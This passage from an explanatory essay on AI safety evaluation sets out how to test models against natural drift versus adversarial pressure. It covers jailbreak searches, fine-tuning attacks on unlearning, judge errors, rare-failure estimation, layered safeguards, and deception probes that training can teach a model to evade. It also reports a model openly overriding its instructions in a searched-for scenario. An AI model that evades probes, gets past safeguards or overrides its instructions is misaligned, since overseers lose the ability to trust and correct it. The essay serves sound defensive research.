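*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a test with real optimization pressure, using further training meant to restore the removed knowledge. After five passes through the training data, accuracy on the removed material was still below 40%, compared with around 50% for most other methods and about 35% for guessing. This shows that relearning was slow under that attack, but five passes of one kind of training can't establish the "complete unlearning" that the paper claims.

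In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning the knowledge in the first place by filtering biology texts with possible dangerous uses out of its pretraining data. Their claim is easier to assess because they state how much adversarial fine-tuning the filtered models withstood. It was up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, and that none of the defenses they tested withstood a combination of attacks.

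In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later found that the filtered model's advantage disappeared under a changed attack. They ran each condition three times, for 293 training steps per run. Resistance to one attack with a large training budget is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a different attack with a smaller one. Rosati and colleagues also prove that measuring how much information a released model holds about the removed material can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because two models can hold equal amounts of information and still respond very differently to the same training.

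The result can depend on how long an attack runs, even when the attack is otherwise unchanged. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defenses against harmful fine-tuning, one of them adapted from an unlearning method. They applied each defense to four models and let the same fine-tuning continue for three passes through the data, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. This count includes any increase, however small, but the average increase was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. One defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs damaged the model's general abilities, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

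Zloczower and colleagues plotted an attack's success rate against its length to see whether doubling the length raised the success rate, a check that Carlini and colleagues had recommended for testing defenses against adversarial attacks. Few papers on defenses for open models make such results easy to compare. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs nine attacks on 21 open models, these papers differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker, and how they measure success.

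Companies that release open-weight models often publish no comparable tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't cover tampering. It identifies only one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, that includes results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

### The claims side by side

The table compares these claims with the main ones from earlier sections. The last column lists later or harder tests. Some of these used a different measure of success, so a poor result there doesn't always contradict the original claim.

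| Claim | Test | Kind of evidence | Later or harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level | Games against opponents trying to play well | Natural drift | A program trained to beat it won 97% of games |
| Better ImageNet scores reflect real progress | The same images, reused for years | Static test that developers searched against | On new images, accuracy fell 11 to 14 points but the ranking barely changed |
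| Apollo Research's probe detects deception | New settings, such as concealed insider trading | Natural drift | With a fixed threshold, it did little better than guessing on models trained to lie |
| Anti-scheming training lasts | Further training for capabilities | Natural drift, if that training didn't reward scheming | In another model, rewards for harmful answers overcame a different kind of safety training |
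| Claude Fable 5 has no universal jailbreak among those FAR.AI tried | 1,500 combinations of known components | Search without feedback | An adaptive search got harmful answers to 5% of single requests |
| Yang and colleagues: ShaPO improves safety robustness | Four new benchmarks and flipped training labels | Natural drift | No adaptive test in the study |
| Zhang and colleagues: larger models are safer | A proof for a simplified model, and flipped labels for 21 real ones | Worst-case guarantee for the simplified model, drift for the real ones | In contest data, general ability explained about 10% of resistance to attacks |
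| Maiya and colleagues: trained character resists adversarial attacks | Eight fixed instructions and one fixed follow-up | Static test | No adaptive test in the study |
| Kutasov and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on agentic misalignment | A fixed set of scenarios | Static test | In a scenario found by search, it openly overrode its instructions in 8 of 20 runs |
| Wang and colleagues: unlearning survives unanticipated fine-tuning | Six unrelated tasks | Natural drift | Longer harmful fine-tuning weakened six other defenses |
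| O'Brien and colleagues: filtered models resist tampering | Up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning | Optimization pressure with a stated budget | The advantage vanished under a changed attack |

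## How can the two kinds of robustness be tested separately?

A developer can measure the gap between a system's robustness to drift and its robustness to optimization pressure by running a single experiment with several *arms*, or groups of tests, that differ only in how the testers choose the cases and how many tries they make. Comparing a figure from a benchmark with one from a paper on attacks can't isolate this gap, because the two studies will usually differ in what they count as a failure, who judges it, and how many tries the tester gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, depend on mismatched comparisons of this kind.

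### Three arms

Every arm must test the same property, using the same judge and the same set of allowed cases. For example, the property might be refusing harmful requests, the judge a particular model with fixed instructions, and the allowed cases all single messages of up to 500 words that make one of 200 harmful requests.

In the *drift arm*, testers draw cases from the setting they care about without consulting the system. In the *pressure arm*, a search uses the system's earlier answers to choose each new message, and the testers raise the number of tries allowed in steps. Comparing only these two arms would be misleading, because the search also gets many more tries. The *blind arm* therefore gets as many tries per request as the search, but draws them all as the drift arm does. A request counts as broken if any of its tries succeeds.

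| Arm | Choice of messages | Tries per request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Ordinary wordings, drawn at random | One per draw | Failure rate in ordinary use |
| Blind | Ordinary wordings, drawn at random | As many as the search gets | Effect of repetition |
| Pressure | Guided by earlier answers | A rising budget | Effect of repetition and guidance together |

Suppose the drift-arm testers pick a request at random 3,000 times, send it in an ordinary wording each time, and see no failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If a given request has probability p of causing a failure on one ordinary try, the probability of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1% for every request, 200 tries per request would produce at least one failure for about 18% of requests.

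Real requests differ in how easy they are to break, but for a given average p, this variation can only lower the figure. The function 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave in p (each further increase in p adds less than the one before), so its average over many requests is never more than its value at the average p. For example, if a tenth of the requests had p = 1% and the rest never failed, the average p would still be 0.1%, but 200 blind tries would break only 8.7% of requests.

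So if a guided search with 200 tries breaks 60% of the requests, repetition accounts for at most 18 percentage points and guidance for at least 42. With 200 requests, the sampling error on the 60% is about 7 points either way, so a cautious tester would attribute only 35 points to guidance.

Only running the blind arm would show how often blind tries succeed, because the calculation gives just an upper bound. At 2,000 tries per request, the same bound rises to 86%, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to guidance, though the true figure for blind tries might be far lower.

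"Guidance" here also includes what the attacker knew before starting. Testers can separate that knowledge from what the attacker learns during the search by adding an arm in which the same attacker writes all 200 messages without seeing any answers.

### How much repetition can do

The blind arm matters because repetition alone can draw harmful answers to many requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, with the wording unchanged. The first column below gives the share of requests for which the model's single most likely answer was harmful, and the second gives the share with at least one harmful answer among the 10,000.

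| Model | Most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording also affect the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request, with no attempt to get around refusals. These often changed the chance by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. The blind arm therefore needs new wordings as well as new answers. If it only repeated one wording, testers would credit guidance with successes that any casual rewording might have produced.

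Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. A mistake rate that hardly matters in the drift arm can produce most of the "successes" in the other two arms.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem can get in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at the software's default randomness setting. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted half. One author read the answers and informally estimated the success rate at about 42%. Many of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

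The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. In the same study, translation-based attacks had the highest success rate of the eight attacks tested when scored by the phrase-matching judge (96.0%) and the lowest when scored by the language model (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for review only translated the request back into English.

The number of tries matters just as much. One attack beat another by 32 points under the original settings but lost by 50 when each was limited to five answers per request, although the limit also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack ran. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running a single-try baseline and also testing unmodified requests with the same budget as the attack, which amounts to a blind arm without the rewording.

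### Estimating failure rates that are too low to see

Three thousand draws without a failure can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in a billion, and the difference is important for a model that answers billions of messages. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

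One way around this is *importance sampling*, which Angell and colleagues use to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They adjust a copy of the model's activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from that copy, and correct for the adjustment. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the unsafe copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

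(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Suppose half the copy's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is half of that, or 1 in 10,000. The weights p/q correct for the testers' choice to provoke failures, so the result still estimates how often the *original* model fails. The test therefore belongs in the drift arm, even though deliberately provoking failures resembles a search.

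The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to reach matching estimates, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the weights. Its estimates can also be too low if the unsafe copy rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give, because answers missing from the sample add nothing to the sum.

For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses *multilevel splitting*, which replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of fairly likely ones. The tester scores each case by how close it comes to failing, finds the score that the top 10% reach, and generates new cases only from that group. The tester then repeats the process on the new cases. Nine such steps lead to events that happen once in a billion cases.

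Parulekar and Liu tested this on models with one to four layers, counting it as a failure when a random input made one particular token the most likely next token. They ran the steps on the model's activations instead of its input text. Earlier methods that looked for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, the most dangerous error for a safety test. But the new method assumes a distribution for the activations, and its accuracy depends on that assumption. An older activation-based method tended to overestimate the rarest events, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer it for that reason.

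### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Developers can also extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior. A query that never produces the behavior in testing may have an elicitation probability of one in a million instead of zero. So even a test in which the behavior never appears contains information about how close the worst queries came to producing it.

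The forecast uses only the worst queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b

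for large n, with constants a and b. This is the *Gumbel-tail* method, named after one of the standard distributions for extremes. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and follow the line out to larger n.

The line is easier to interpret when the probabilities are written as powers of ten. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the method it should shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

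To check such forecasts, the team had a model write queries meant to get instructions out of Anthropic's Claude models, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

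Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute because the probability can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The importance-sampling estimates from Angell and colleagues could replace the fixed-sentence measure for models whose weights are available.

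Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure over a whole deployment. Because many small risks add up, this chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous.

The forecast's main assumption is that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. It therefore extends the drift arm only to more cases of the same kind. A developer who expects new kinds of users has to collect a new test set from them or, if the new distribution is close enough to the old one, use the density-ratio bound. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts, or attackers who adjust their queries to the model. The misuse attempts in their experiments amount to a very large blind arm.

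### Plotting risk against the cost of the search

In tests of robustness to optimization pressure, a single attack success rate discards most of the information. If an attack breaks one model on the first try and another on the tenth, the success rate after ten tries is 100% for both. Security engineers have long rated systems by their *work factor*, the effort needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language models.

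An attack can send up to ten messages per request. For each message limit λ, R(λ) is the share of requests broken within λ messages, and C(λ) is the average computation used on a request by then. A *risk-compute curve* plots R against C as λ increases. C counts arithmetic operations, using the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. A 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion operations. The total includes any gradients and any second model that the attack uses, so very different attacks can be plotted on the same axis. One summary of the curve is the *compute to 50% risk*, the smallest C at which the attack has broken half the requests.

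Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is a good subject because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, and, in brackets, the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded within ten messages.

| Latest training stage | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting with feedback | Known disguises, picked at random |
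|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Preferences between answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

Training on example answers made the model much harder to break, but each of the two later stages made it easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have made the model less likely to refuse, though they didn't test these explanations. A developer who ran the pressure arm after the second stage but not the third would have released a considerably weaker model than the one tested.

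The attack in the last column is a blind arm in the terms used here, because at each step it picks a known disguise at random from a library of old attacks and ignores the earlier answers. On every version of Tulu 3, it reached 50% risk with less computation than either guided attack. After the third stage, rewriting with feedback succeeded on more requests within ten messages (75% against 67%) but used about twice the computation. Whether guidance helps therefore depends on what limits the attacker. The limit is the number of messages for someone whose account will be closed after a few suspicious ones, and computation for someone with downloaded weights, so the pressure arm should report both.

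Computation is a poor scale for comparing models of different sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gradient-guided search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the largest model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each message takes about 15 times as much computation to process, which accounts for most of the increase.

The study also shows why testing with only one kind of search isn't enough. Rewriting succeeded on 75% of requests to a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, compared with 98% for the original. But gradient-guided search succeeded on 67%, compared with 36% for the original. The extra training had used attacks written in natural language, while gradient-guided search finds strings that don't resemble natural language.

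All the models were small, and the researchers used an automatic judge to score success and did not adapt any attack to a particular defense. Ten messages is also a short search, so "not reached" in the table means only that ten were not enough.

### Was the searcher any good?

If the pressure arm finds nothing, either there is nothing to find among the allowed cases or the search was too weak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company that tests each new model with the same attacker could therefore see the attack success rate keep falling even if the models' safeguards never improved.

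Testers can check a search for failures by planting one and seeing whether the search finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for image classifiers. The tester replaces the last layer of a defended network with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of a photograph from copies altered by the maximum the attacker may use. Once the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy in the second group is an error within the attacker's reach. If the original attack finds no error in the modified network, it was too weak to support any claim about the original network.

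Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The planted failure also has to be hard enough to find, because an attack that finds only what random tries also find isn't necessarily strong. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. Passing the check doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough for the real system, where failures may be harder to find.

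Something similar should work for language models. Testers could fine-tune a copy of the model to comply when a harmful request comes with a certain kind of justification, and give that copy to the attackers without telling them about the change. The planted weakness must be the kind the search is supposed to find. If the trigger were a random password, no search would guess it, so missing it wouldn't show how good the search is.

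The blind arm provides another check on the search and requires no extra testing. If guided search breaks fewer requests than blind tries with the same budget, the search is probably faulty. It is probably also faulty if it still finds no failing input when the testers lift every limit on how far it may change the input, because a failing input is then certain to exist. Jones and colleagues mention two other ways a search can miss failures: it may settle on a mediocre solution, or it may vary the wrong thing, such as the wording of a message when the weakness is in a tool's output.

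Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough to test a defense, because the attacks' inventors tuned those settings to earlier defenses. They advise people who have built a defense to try as hard as they can to break it. Few people do this well with their own work, which is a practical reason to have outsiders test robustness to optimization pressure.

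### Several safeguards at once

Commercial systems combine several safeguards, and testers may be tempted to measure each one separately and multiply. Suppose two safeguards see the same messages and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10%, then 1% gets past both when ρ is 0, but 6.4% when ρ is 0.6.

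Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers confuse three quantities here. The first is whether separate searches against each safeguard break the same *requests*. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same *message*, which is what the formula requires. The third is how often a search against the complete system succeeds. None of these determines the others, because one safeguard may catch a message that defeats another.

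They measured all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests, a search built new messages from the most successful earlier ones, and they ran every search three times. Excluding the strongest safeguard, separate searches against two safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the search against the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62, so nearly all of this overlap could come from some requests being easier to break than others, rather than from weaknesses the safeguards share.

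The combined safeguards were weaker than separate tests of each one suggested. Those tests predicted that 47% of requests would get through six safeguards together, but 57% got through when the search attacked all six at once. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped less than half as much as predicted. The combination also refused more harmless requests than expected. Adding up each safeguard's separate mistakes gave a predicted refusal rate of 60% for all seven together, but they refused 83% of the harmless requests tested.

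The seventh safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, by itself cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%. But when a language model rewrote its own messages instead, it got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget. A safeguard's failure rate in the pressure arm therefore depends as much on the search used as on the safeguard.

The study's results are also a good reason to repeat every search. On a second model, Llama 2 7B, the first two runs without safeguards correlated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. After a third run, the average correlation without safeguards fell to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it. With only two runs, the researchers would have reported a clear result that the third run did not support.

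### Probes

Two of the seven safeguards were probes. The better one separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, it blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests to Vicuna and none of the 100 messages that the search produced. So the three arms work for probes as they do for refusals when the pressure is applied through the probe's inputs.

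Testing a probe against pressure applied through the weights requires a different setup. The experimenter fits one probe to a model, makes three copies of the model, and trains them all on the same new data for the same number of steps. The first copy is the drift arm and gets no other training signal. For the second, training also subtracts a penalty whenever the probe's score is high. The third gets a penalty of the same size, but based on a random direction in the activations. This third copy corresponds to the blind arm and is needed because any penalty may disturb a model somewhat.

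Suppose the probe's AUROC was 0.95 at the start and, without refitting, is 0.88 on the first copy, 0.60 on the second and 0.86 on the third. Ordinary further training lowered it by 0.07, and the disturbance from a penalty lowered it by another 0.02. The remaining drop of 0.26 on the second copy comes from pressure on this particular probe. The strength of the penalty and the number of steps are the search budget, so testers should raise both gradually and plot the result.

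The judge must establish which answers are lies without using the probe. Otherwise a model that has become honest looks the same as one that has learned to evade detection, since both get low scores from the probe. In some test cases, telling the truth should require disobeying an instruction. If honesty and obedience always coincide, the probe could be detecting either one. The testers can also fit a new probe to the second copy to check whether that copy's activations still contain the information about lying.

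### Evaluations

When a developer uses an evaluation to choose among versions of a model, that choice puts optimization pressure on the score. Testing robustness to this pressure requires the old questions that guided the choice, new questions written by the same procedure, and the scores of all the versions, including the rejected ones.

Suppose a developer trains 25 versions and releases the one with the fewest failures on the old questions. The 25 versions average 5% failures on the old questions and 6% on the fresh ones, and this one-point difference is drift. The released version's failure rate rises from 3% to 6%. One of those three points comes from drift and the other two come from selection. A developer who saves every version can measure the effect of selection directly. Recht and colleagues had to infer it from a trend across ten years of image classifiers, because nobody had kept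 the ones that scored badly.

The samples have to be large. With 400 fresh questions, the released version's failure rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is too large to detect a two-point difference reliably. With 4,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. The fresh questions also should not be used in any later choice between versions, because they are no longer fresh once they have influenced one.

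Fresh questions don't help if the model can detect that they are part of a test, so evaluation awareness needs a separate experiment.

### What a proof could add

The pressure arm only gives a lower limit on how often a system can fail, because a better search might find more failures. A mathematical proof can give an upper limit that holds for any search, whatever its budget. If a search fools a classifier on 25% of images, and a proof rules out any successful attack on 60% of them, then the best possible attack would succeed on between 25% and 40% of the images.

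Some defenses for image classifiers come with a proof of robustness and are called *certified defenses*. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that networks with these guarantees had not yet matched the robustness of networks trained against attacks. A developer might therefore reasonably have preferred a network trained against attacks, which did better in practice but came without a proof.

For language models, the harder problem is defining the set of allowed cases. A proof needs a set that can be described mathematically, such as every message made by replacing at most three words of a given message with synonyms from a list. For refusals, the relevant set is every message that asks for a particular piece of information, and nobody knows how to define that precisely. Proofs may be more practical for parts of a system that take numerical inputs. For example, testers can calculate exactly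 how large a change in the activations a linear probe can withstand, though they would still need a search to find out which changes a typed message could cause.
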